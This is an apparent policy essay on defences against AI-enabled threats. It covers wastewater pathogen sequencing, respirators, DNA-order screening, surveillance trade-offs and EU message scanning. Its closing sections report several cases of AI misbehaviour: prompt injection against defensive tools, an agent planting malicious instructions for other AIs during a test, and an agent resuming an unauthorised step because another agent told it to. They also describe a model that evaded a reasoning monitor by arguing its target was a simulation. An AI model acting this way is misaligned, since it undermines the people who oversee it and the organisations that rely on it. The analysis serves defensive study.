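The usual alternative is PCR, which copies and detects a stretch of genetic material chosen in advance. It is cheap and sensitive but misses anything that lacks that stretch. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes how mutations in the Covid virus forced laboratories to redesign their tests, and none of those tests would have detected a completely different virus.

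Some laboratories use a panel of molecular "bait" to pull known viruses out of a sample before sequencing. *Evaluating metagenomics and targeted approaches for diagnosis and surveillance of viruses* found that a panel for 3,153 viruses was at least 10 to 100 times more sensitive than untargeted sequencing. But a panel may miss a virus unlike any on its list.

Untargeted sequencing and PCR work best together. A laboratory can use untargeted sequencing to find a new virus, then use the virus's sequence to design a PCR test that thousands of other laboratories can run cheaply. Replacing PCR with sequencing everywhere would make monitoring known diseases more expensive and often less sensitive.

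### What ten days are worth

While an outbreak grows exponentially with doubling time d, detecting it when a share p1 of people have caught it, instead of a larger share p2, gains

d × log2(p2 / p1) days.

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of the population is infected instead of 1% gains about ten days, because a tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings. In a city of a million people, that means 1,000 infections at the time of detection instead of 10,000. An attacker who infected many people at once would make both detection dates earlier, but they would still be about ten days apart.

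Laboratory delays reduce this gain. SecureBio's partners once warned a local health department seven days after collecting a sample, their fastest time as of March 2026. In seven days, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold, so a sample taken at 0.1% leads to a warning only at 0.5%. If hospitals would have raised the alarm at 1% anyway, the warning comes three days earlier. Cutting the delay to three days, as SecureBio hopes to do eventually, would raise the gain to seven days. Sampling only once a week adds another three or four days of delay on average.

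Early detection reduces infections only if officials act on it. If a city's response would stop an outbreak from growing, ordering it ten days earlier would prevent about nine tenths of the infections. If officials spend those ten days arguing about whether the signal is real, the city will have paid for the surveillance system without preventing any infections.

When no city can contain a pandemic, the main benefit of early detection is an earlier start on vaccines and tests. Researchers designed Covid vaccines within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of that year. Getting the genome earlier brings the first doses forward only if companies and regulators take the threat seriously before many people are ill.

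### What existing systems have found

The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater sequencing data comes from CASPER, a US network that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. With about a billion read pairs per sample, the network detected the bird flu virus H5N1 during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles.

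CASPER once detected measles in an area with a single known case among more than a million people, and by March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio notes that nobody has yet counted the cases the network missed, so its sensitivity is uncertain. The network also found mumps downstream of an international airport and matched it to a vaccine used outside the United States, which suggests that a traveller had recently been vaccinated.

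The company Biobot monitored 14 sites during the 2026 football World Cup, using a panel that covers more than 3,000 viruses. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that the 579 samples contained 133 viral species relevant to human health. None was Ebola or a similarly dangerous virus, although a large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Biobot's *Old virus, new data* reports that an earlier search by the company found measles in 12 US counties, some in states with no known cases. Hawaii's health department responded by alerting doctors and the public.

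England's wastewater programme covers about 25 million people. *Sewage detectives* (UKHSA, 2026) explains that the UK Health Security Agency tests each sample for several known viruses and also runs untargeted sequencing. So far the targeted tests show only whether a virus is present, not how its level is changing. Over the next year the agency plans to add measles, bird flu and two microbes of concern for drug resistance, the fungus *Candidozyma auris* and a dangerous form of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

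All of these detections were of pathogens that scientists already knew. They are good evidence that the systems can find rare viruses in sewage, but much weaker evidence that staff would recognise a new one in time.

### The $80 million proposal and the budget

Fist and colleagues' low-regret recommendations include a federal early-warning system costing $80 million a year. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm divides the money as follows. The detection figures come from simulations.

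| Part | Yearly cost | Average per airport | Simulated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | $2.2 million | Before 0.015% of air travellers catch it |
| Aircraft wastewater at 6 airports | $10 million | $1.7 million | Before 0.04% of travellers catch it |
| Clinical samples negative for known pathogens | $26 million | – | No figure |

The swabs would detect a virus with a three-day doubling time about four days before aircraft wastewater sampling would, if both could pick it up. Grimm worked for the group that is now SecureBio's detection team, which could benefit from such a programme, so an independent check of the simulations would be worthwhile. The $80 million excludes most of the cost of responding to alerts.

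The American wastewater surveillance network is already short of secure funding. The American Society for Microbiology says the network has relied entirely on supplemental money, more than $500 million so far. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* reports that the money will run out unless Congress acts. The Trump administration proposed cutting wastewater funding from $125 million to $25 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Take Action By Jan 30!*, an appeal by the advocacy group People's CDC.

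The 2027 budget request from the CDC, the US public health agency, supports a new system called Biothreat Radar, which includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. But the administration also wants deep cuts to health agencies. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject the wider plan, as it did the year before. The CDC's programme for sequencing pathogens receives $43 million a year, while the agency estimates that it needs up to $175 million, according to ASM. Britain has allocated £3 million to expand its own programme.

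### Does it pay without an AI threat?

Anthropic argues that investments in biological defence are worthwhile wherever a threat comes from, but gives no figures. The claim is easiest to support for wastewater sampling with targeted tests. With the results, hospitals can prepare for a wave of influenza or norovirus, health departments can look for unvaccinated people near where measles was detected, and infection-control teams can look for resistant bacteria before they spread through a ward.

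PCR and panels can do much of this more cheaply, so the case for adding untargeted sequencing depends mainly on new natural epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues estimate a 1% yearly chance of a Covid-sized pandemic. At that rate, the proposed system would cost about $8 billion per pandemic. They cite a benefit of $1.3 trillion from having vaccine capacity three months sooner, or about $14 billion a day. If the system brought vaccines forward by even one day on average, it would be worth its cost without any AI threat.

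That calculation counts benefits to the whole world, but American taxpayers would pay for the system. If the United States received a quarter of the benefit, vaccine work would have to start a little over two days earlier for the system to cover its cost. The system would gain no time if another country identified the virus first. It still looks worth paying for, but only if its warnings lead to earlier vaccine work.

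### False alarms, silent spread and lost funding

In 2025 a contractor sequencing US wastewater reported fragments of the Covid virus together with apparently synthetic material, and could not rule out a malicious source. The report, which was full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) says it took several days and urgent expert help to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

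False alarms will outnumber real ones even in a very accurate system. Suppose 20 sites each test one sample a day, and one sample in 10,000 causes a serious false alarm. The system would produce about 0.7 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new epidemic arrives once in 20 years, officials will see about 15 false alarms for each real one. BioWatch, the US network of air samplers for biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials partly because of false positives.

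A correct detection can also mislead. Several US wastewater sites detected H5 influenza in 2024, and health departments began expensive investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and from washing farm vehicles, not from infected people. In 2026, Biobot traced a rubella signal to a probable source in a research facility but could not confirm it because it had no suitable PCR test for wastewater.

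Diseases that spread before symptoms appear are one of the best reasons for biosurveillance, because hospitals would notice them late. But officials would have to act on a genetic sequence alone, without sick patients to persuade the public. The samples must also contain the pathogen. Nasal swabs, for example, would be a poor way to find HIV, which can spread for years before people fall ill. For this reason, SecureBio is studying the blood supply as another source of samples.

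Interest also fades between epidemics. A system that closes for three years loses its trained staff and its record of what is normal at each site, so restarting it during an outbreak would be slow. Routine uses, such as tracking measles and influenza, may help protect the budget because they give health departments data they can use every year.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Some defences, such as reusable respirators, work without early detection. These are tight-fitting rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one covering the nose and mouth cuts the hazardous material the wearer inhales by 90%. Reusable respirators can last for years, whereas hospitals normally discard disposable N95 respirators after a shift or less. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe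 pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

Strong laboratory evidence shows that respirators filter well, but results from trials in hospitals and clinics are less clear. In a US trial by Radonovich and colleagues (2019), 8.2% of health workers told to wear N95s caught influenza in a season, compared with 7.2% of those told to wear surgical masks. Loeb and colleagues (2022) found Covid in 9.3% of an N95 group and 10.5% of a surgical-mask group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Neither trial had an unmasked group, and staff could catch the viruses at home or in the canteen. Respirators probably protect people who wear them throughout their exposure, but handing them out with instructions achieves less.

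If a government bought respirators and spare filters for 10 million essential workers at $40 each, and they lasted ten years, the stock would cost $40 million a year before storage and fitting. At a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, that is $4 billion per pandemic, or $400 per respirator. The stock would pay for itself if each respirator prevented that much in losses during a pandemic, about two days' wages. That seems likely for nurses and power-station operators if they have tried the masks on beforehand, since respirators muffle speech and don't seal over beards.

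Cleaner indoor air protects people before anyone knows there is an outbreak. Ventilation replaces the air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps disable viruses and bacteria. Doubling the flow of clean air roughly halves the dose of pathogen that people breathe in from an infected person across the room. A 20% chance of infection would fall to about 11%. Someone sitting next to the infected person would benefit less.

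The best results for ultraviolet lamps come from places where people share air for long periods. In Philadelphia schools in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that measles infected 13% of susceptible children in classes with the lamps and 54% in classes without. Later school trials had weaker results, perhaps because children also mixed on buses and at home. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs, and 35% caught the infection from untreated air and 9.5% when the lamps were on. In Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference that could be due to chance.

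Evidence supports using cleaner air to reduce infection within a room, but doesn't show how much cleaner air would slow an epidemic across a country. A classroom filter that costs $150 a year in total would pay for itself if it saved one parent a day off work, and it also removes smoke and pollen. Filters in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms are therefore a good candidate for a no-regret measure, but refitting every building is not. Newer kinds of ultraviolet lamp first need larger trials, including checks on the ozone they produce.

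### The four questions

In future A, wastewater sampling for known diseases probably pays for itself in large cities. Untargeted sequencing at major airports probably does too if governments are ready to act on the results, since natural pandemics alone could justify the cost. If governments don't act on the results, the sequencing is not even low-regret, because the money is wasted in every future.

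The main harms are needless school closures or travel bans after a false alarm, and loss of trust when officials withdraw a warning. Samples also contain human DNA, which laboratories must remove before they publish the data.

National governments usually pay for the sequencing, while local health departments must investigate the alerts. Other countries get much of the benefit of an early warning, and they may respond by closing their borders. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, and many governments banned flights from the region within days. A fund to compensate countries that report early would reduce the incentive to withhold reports.

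Governments can end sampling contracts fairly easily, so they could start with a few airports and expand if the results are good. Reselling respirator stocks is harder, but governments risk only what they paid for them.

### What the alarm needs behind it

A health official needs to know how surprising a signal is in that particular place. Center for Health Security's examples suggest how different the first step should be:

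| Signal | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax in Uvalde, Texas | Bacteria common in the local environment | Record it as background |
| Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami | Unclear, and unexpected there | Investigate |
| Nipah virus in Nashville | Laboratory error | Test again before acting |
| Engineered sequence in H5N1 | Possibly deliberate | Get urgent expert assessment |

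Biobot sent reports to health departments within 12 hours, on average, of a worrying detection. The departments asked how confident they should be in a weak signal and what to tell the public. They need those answers before an emergency, along with a named person who can order action, a laboratory that can quickly make a confirmatory test, and money for local staff to look for patients. PulseNet, a US network that traces food poisoning by comparing bacterial DNA, combined its technology with standard methods, data sharing and local training. According to the Center for Health Security, it prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year.

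A government could test its readiness cheaply by sending a health department a realistic but fictional signal, clearly marked as an exercise, on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes someone to decide what to do.

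## Defences that depend on surveillance

Wastewater testing can detect a new virus in a city without revealing who has it. Other defences against AI-enabled threats work only by monitoring identifiable people, which can harm them. That harm should be counted among a defence's downsides, and its size depends largely on what the system observes.

| Kind of surveillance | Examples | Whom it can identify |
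|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sampling | Tests of wastewater or airport air | Normally nobody |
| Transaction screening | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA or access to powerful AI models | Customers who ask for something dangerous |
| General monitoring | Message scanning, compulsory identity checks, pooled network records | Nearly everyone |

Measures lower in the table intrude more on people's liberty. Sewage from a million people reveals nothing about any one of them once the laboratory has removed human DNA. An order for synthetic DNA may reveal a laboratory's unpublished project, but few people place such orders. Private messages reveal illnesses, friendships and political views, and people can avoid a scanner only by giving up the services that use it.

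The boundaries between these kinds can be unclear. A sewage sample from a single building is much less anonymous than one from a city. An AI company does transaction screening when it checks the identity of security researchers who want a model that is good at hacking, but general monitoring when it reads every conversation with a popular chatbot.

Fist and colleagues want internet, cloud, financial and security companies to pool network records so that they can track an AI-run attack across thousands of targets. The companies would build the system with the NSA or CISA. Ordinary users would lose little privacy if the companies shared only the addresses of attackers' machines, but if they shared everyone's traffic, analysts could work out which clinic or political group a person contacts.

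### Screening DNA orders and access to AI models

A company that makes synthetic DNA uses software to compare each ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the material. Anthropic proposes making such checks compulsory for these companies and for makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Fist and colleagues support an amendment before the US Congress that would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

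The checks needn't be expensive. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour to resolve at $60 an hour. Staff would cost $60,000 a year, or 60 cents per order received.

An attacker might split an order among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking fragment, or find a supplier that doesn't screen. AI can also help disguise an order. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. Suppliers could detect split orders by comparing records, but this would create a central list of who is working on what.

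AI developers can similarly reserve their models' most dangerous abilities for users they have vetted. Anthropic asks governments to help design the vetting, so that many defenders can use AI to secure their systems without criminals getting the same help. Vetting doesn't stop anyone from using an openly available model with similar abilities. It can also exclude honest people, such as a self-taught researcher with no employer to vouch for them, and it gives whoever sets the rules considerable power over who may do research.

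### The case for watching closely

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for much broader surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. They couldn't have removed all the glass and metal either. Even if only a few people had wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been lost.

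Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

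In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argues that civilisation would need real-time surveillance everywhere to cope with any invention that would devastate it by default, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appears. He leaves open whether technological development will lead to such an invention, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it won't. He also describes narrower measures that would protect against some of the dangers, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

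A related argument is that hardening can't succeed alone, because defenders would need an answer to every weapon that a very capable AI could design cheaply. One feared example is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. If defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each of ten such weapons, they would have about a 35% chance of stopping them all. Defences also take years to install, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. On this view, hardening lets society safely release more capable models, but governments must still control the most dangerous ones.

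This argument supports controlling dangerous models and materials more strongly than it supports monitoring everyone. If an attack requires a huge data centre or a rare ingredient, inspectors can watch a few sites, but if a laptop and common chemicals are enough, controlling the inputs could become almost as intrusive as general monitoring. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether future weapons will depend on such scarce inputs.

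In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. Harsh surveillance might even make more people want to attack the society that imposes it.

### The case against concentrated power

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defences that don't put more power in a few hands. Secure software and cleaner air are good examples because they protect people without giving anyone a record of what they do. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9%. But he also took seriously the danger of an AI-supported totalitarian world government, and argued that giving all power to one organisation to prevent disaster would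 create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape".

AI makes this danger worse by removing a practical limit on surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers to watch some 16 million people. Software could read every message without such a large network of staff or informers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a similar change in how people could seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do those jobs might need far fewer people to cooperate.

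A monitoring system would help such a leader find opponents before they could organise. Bostrom's argument and Buterin's are therefore both about unlikely disasters, and people who take only one of them seriously will view surveillance very differently from people who take only the other seriously.

### Finding 100 attackers among 100 million people

General monitoring can also flag far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose a government screens 100 million people, 100 of whom are attackers, with a system that detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged is an attacker. If each case takes one investigator a day, checking them all would take about 450 investigators a year.

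A second, equally accurate test that is independent of the first would leave about 98 attackers and 100 innocent people flagged. But real tests are rarely independent. Both might flag a novelist researching a story about a plague, for example. Attackers who know about the system will also change their behaviour, so the 99% detection rate probably wouldn't last.

Screening a smaller group works much better. Suppose 50 of the attackers need synthetic DNA and suppliers have 100,000 innocent customers. The first test, applied only to customers, would flag about 50 attackers and 100 innocent people. It would miss the attackers who don't need synthetic DNA, but about one in three of the people it flagged would be an attacker.

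Supporters of message scanning reply that false alarms are manageable. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compares scanning with airport scanners and speed cameras, which also make errors but are used with procedures designed to protect innocent people from them. It adds that critics predicted a very large number of false alarms from PhotoDNA, a tool that finds copies of known abuse images, and that this did not happen.

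Figures from the EU partly support this. EU law has for several years allowed companies to voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse. In a 2025 report on that law, the European Commission says Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items its matching software flagged in 2024, about 0.5%. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide that year and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 9.6 million items, so the true rate must be far lower.

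These results are good because most of the software looks for copies of known files. Finding new abuse images or adults grooming children is harder. At Yubo, a social app that searches for both, moderators took no action in 20% of automatically flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Software looking for plans for a new kind of attack would also have no known copies to match. Attackers are also probably much rarer than groomers on a social app, so innocent people would make up a much larger share of those flagged.

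### How purposes widen

A government may build a system for one purpose and later use it for another. When Singapore introduced its TraceTogether contact-tracing programme in 2020, ministers said they would use the data only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were taking part, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. The existing criminal procedure code already allowed this, so no new law was needed. After public criticism, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

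A legal ban doesn't always stop police from using data collected for public health. In late 2021 police in the German city of Mainz used data from Luca, an app for checking in to restaurants, to find witnesses to a fatal fall. The law allowed the data to be used only for contact tracing, and prosecutors later apologised. Germany's official contact-tracing app kept its record of encounters on users' phones, so there was no central database from which police could have requested a similar list.

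A surveillance system's purpose can also widen before the system exists. TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* reports that lawmakers extended a draft EU law on message scanning from links, pictures and videos to text. These notable cases are not a fair sample, and nobody seems to have counted the systems that stayed within their original purpose. But the cases show that a promise about how the government will use data is weak protection once the data exist.

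### Europe's message-scanning law

The EU's dispute over "Chat Control", the critics' name for scanning messages for child abuse material, is a useful test because a general monitoring system against terrorists or criminals would raise the same questions. The permanent law the Commission proposed in 2022 would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Meanwhile, a temporary exemption from the EU's privacy rules let providers scan messages voluntarily.

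On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, strongly objected. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that its director called the material crucial to criminal investigations. The exemption expired on 3 April, but in July the EU revived it until 3 April 2028, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages.

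Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a leaked German cable, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, and to require approval in advance.

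The treatment of encryption is also uncertain. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments. The proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on users' devices before messages are encrypted. Negotiators had not reached an agreement as of 2 December, and the talks were due to end on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force until 2028.

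### What lowers the cost, and by how much

Aggregation, which means reporting totals instead of individual records, gives the strongest protection because nobody has a list of names to misuse. It works for questions such as whether measles is spreading in a city, but it can't identify an attacker. Totals for very small groups can still expose individuals.

Keeping data for only a short time limits what a thief or a later government can find. The Commission reports that most companies that scan messages in the EU keep detected material for at most 12 months. But investigators may need older records; the SolarWinds attack, for example, went unnoticed for about nine months. Deleting data also doesn't remove copies that a company has already given to the police. Anthropic wants AI developers to retain data for a short time so that governments can track misuse, but any company that now deletes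 its data immediately would then store more.

To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have grounds to search a particular person's data. This protects most innocent people, but it doesn't help find an attacker whom nobody suspects. Judges may also hear only the government's side. The secret US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, though officials may have withdrawn or changed weak requests before the court ruled.

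Audits can show whether a system works and whether staff are misusing it, but only if the operators collect comparable data. In the European Commission's report on message scanning, Microsoft gave no error rate, and Meta counted as errors only the items it restored after users appealed. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, points out that the Commission couldn't link the companies' reports to convictions. His *Chat control evaluation report* also notes that the Commission found the data "insufficient" to say definitively whether the law was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate. An audit should have consequences, such as suspending a system whose operator can't measure its errors.

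Expiry dates make legislators vote again, with evidence they didn't have the first time. The deadline in the EU's ePrivacy derogation led to a vote, and the derogation lapsed. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. An expiry clause should therefore require operators to switch the system off and delete its data.

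Processing data on the user's device works well when the result stays there, as with a phone that privately warns its owner of contact with an infected person. It protects people much less when the phone reports its owner to someone else. Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* reports that more than 500 scientists warned in a 2025 open letter that scanning on the device "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption. They also feared that governments would widen its purpose. A scanner built to find abuse images could search for political cartoons if someone changed its list of target images, and users might have no way to tell.

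### When a system that works is the most regretted

In the earlier worked example, scanning all private messages scored 9 points in future B, where misuse of AI spreads widely, and pathogen early warning scored 8. In an additional future E, misuse is just as widespread, but an abusive government comes to power and uses the scanner to find journalists and opponents. If the scanner still prevents as much crime but this abuse subtracts 40 points, its score is −31. If early warning still scores 8, the regret of having chosen scanning is 39, by far the largest in the example.

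A more accurate scanner wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also find opponents more accurately. If B and E were the only possible futures, scanning would have a higher expected score than early warning only if the chance of E were below 2.5%. A yearly chance of 0.1% that an abusive government takes over adds up to about 3% over 30 years, which is above that threshold.

These numbers are invented, and Bostrom's scenario could reverse the result. If only general monitoring could prevent attacks that destroy whole cities, the regret from not having it would be far larger than 39. A government using minimax regret would then choose whichever option avoids the more extreme disaster, however unlikely. Governments therefore have to judge how likely each disaster is, and they can reduce both risks by looking first for narrower measures against the most dangerous weapons.

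### The four questions

In future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, anonymous sampling can pay for itself, as wastewater tests probably do in large cities. DNA screening might cost slightly more than it saves, because very few people try to order a pathogen. But it is still a strong low-regret measure. If it cost a country $20 million a year, preventing one $20 billion attack every 1,000 years would cover the cost. Checking users of the most dangerous AI models is also low-regret if the checks are quick and honest researchers can appeal. General monitoring fails in future A, as message scanning did in the worked example.

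General monitoring can do severe harm if a future government is abusive. It also creates a store of private information that criminals could steal. Transaction screening can do similar harm on a smaller scale if officials use it to block rivals or unpopular research.

Suppliers and their customers pay for DNA screening, while everyone benefits from fewer attacks. The harm from general monitoring falls mostly on the people being monitored, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Journalists, lawyers and political minorities could be harmed most.

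Governments can end wastewater sampling or change the rules for DNA orders without much difficulty. They can also repeal a monitoring law, but they can't recover data that others have copied, and a government that is abusing the monitoring system is unlikely to repeal the law.

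## Dependencies created by using AI for defence

An AI system that watches a company's own network for intruders affects far fewer people than one that reads everyone's messages. Its main drawback, which is easy to overlook, is that the company comes to depend on the system and its supplier. The company suffers if the supplier has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws access, and an attacker who takes over the system can do anything the company allowed the system to do.

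### Why defenders want AI

Attacks can now generate more log entries than people can read in time. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. At a minute each, one analyst would need about seven working weeks to read them all. The company's own AI agents worked out what had happened in hours, and the company estimates that this would usually take days. Its AI system for sorting security alerts had also raised the first alarm.

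Attackers using AI can finish before a security team has met to discuss the problem. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a campaign that compromised thousands of logins in under six hours. The attacker built the system behind it from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. Criminals are also using AI against flaws that have no patch yet. *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Google disrupted one such attempt in May.

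AI can also search records too numerous for people to review in practice. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken about 85 people a year.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure labour saved rather than attacks stopped. Faster detection also has limited use if nobody can act on it, as the backlog of unfixed flaws from Project Glasswing shows. Still, a large organisation that relies only on people to read its alerts will probably leave most of them unread.

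### Outages and price rises

On 23 November 2026, requests to all of Anthropic's current models failed more often than usual for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A company whose emergency plan was to switch from one Claude model to another would have gained little from it.

The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites 98.95% availability for Anthropic's service to business software, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%. That is about 92 hours of downtime a year instead of 53 minutes. The article attributes the downtime to a shortage of computing power. If so, an attack on many companies at once could make outages more likely, because all the victims would want to use the same models at the same time.

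Prices can rise quickly too. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much to use as GPT-5.4, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6. Both companies had also ended large discounts for business customers. Switching to a Chinese supplier would not necessarily avoid such increases. Fast Company Middle East reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised its prices by 83% in early 2026.

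Suppliers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, so attackers can increase a victim's bill by creating decoy activity, of the kind Hugging Face found in its log. If a company caps its monthly spending, its detector might switch off in the middle of an attack.

### Access that somebody else controls

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. It had to send them real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the company then used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen logins in the log never left the company.

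OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives security teams models with fewer filters, according to Vectra AI, a security company. That solves the immediate problem, but Hugging Face still needs OpenAI's permission to use those models.

Governments can also cut off access. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the US government considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but decided against it after the company added safeguards. If the limits had been imposed, a European hospital that used one of these models to guard its network might have had to replace the model at short notice.

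Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. But the company must buy or rent hardware to run it, keep the model up to date, and accept that it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

### Wide permissions and planted instructions

To stop an intruder, an AI tool needs the power to disable accounts, disconnect machines and block traffic, and anyone who takes control of the tool can use those powers against its owner. Noam observes in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that compromising the AI that controls a network is enough to bring the network down. *Google ai zero day exploit stopped*, from thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that Google's threat researchers have seen attackers increasingly target the add-on skills and data connections that make AI systems useful. Powerful security software can also do great damage without an attacker, as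 CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

An attacker may be able to manipulate a defensive AI tool without breaking into it. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the data it is analysing as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An attacker can therefore put a sentence in an email or log entry that the model follows as if its owner had written it, which is called prompt injection. Defensive tools are especially exposed because they have to process text written by attackers.

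In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills, an AI agent planted malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents can also trust one another too much. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent stopped because it judged the next step to be unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Filters can remove some planted instructions, but it is safer to assume that others will get through and to limit what a defensive AI tool can do.

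### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Two detectors are much better than one only if they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But the two may run on the same model, or have learned from the same examples. If a fraction β of each detector's misses has a shared cause and q is the miss rate, both detectors miss about

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

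With β at 30%, both detectors miss 3% of attacks for a shared reason. Each misses another 7% for separate reasons, and these misses overlap in about 0.5% of attacks. In total, about 3.5% of attacks get past both detectors, more than three times the 1% that would if the detectors failed independently.

| Checks in use | Attacks that every check misses |
|---|---|
| One AI detector | 10% |
| Two independent AI detectors | 1% |
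| Two AI detectors with 30% of misses shared | 3.5% |
| Three AI detectors with the same shared misses | 3.0% |
| Two AI detectors with 30% of misses shared, plus an independent non-AI check that misses 40% | 1.4% |

A third detector of the same kind catches almost no additional attacks. Adding a much cruder check, which misses 40% of attacks, more than halves the total number missed because it fails for different reasons than the detectors do.

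Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own models' misbehaviour and found a blind spot in the type that reads a model's written reasoning. In the most serious case, the model had argued that its target was only a simulation, and the monitor accepted the argument and raised no alarm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same sort of behaviour. A model that deliberately withheld good defences would be a worse problem, because every copy of it might do the same.

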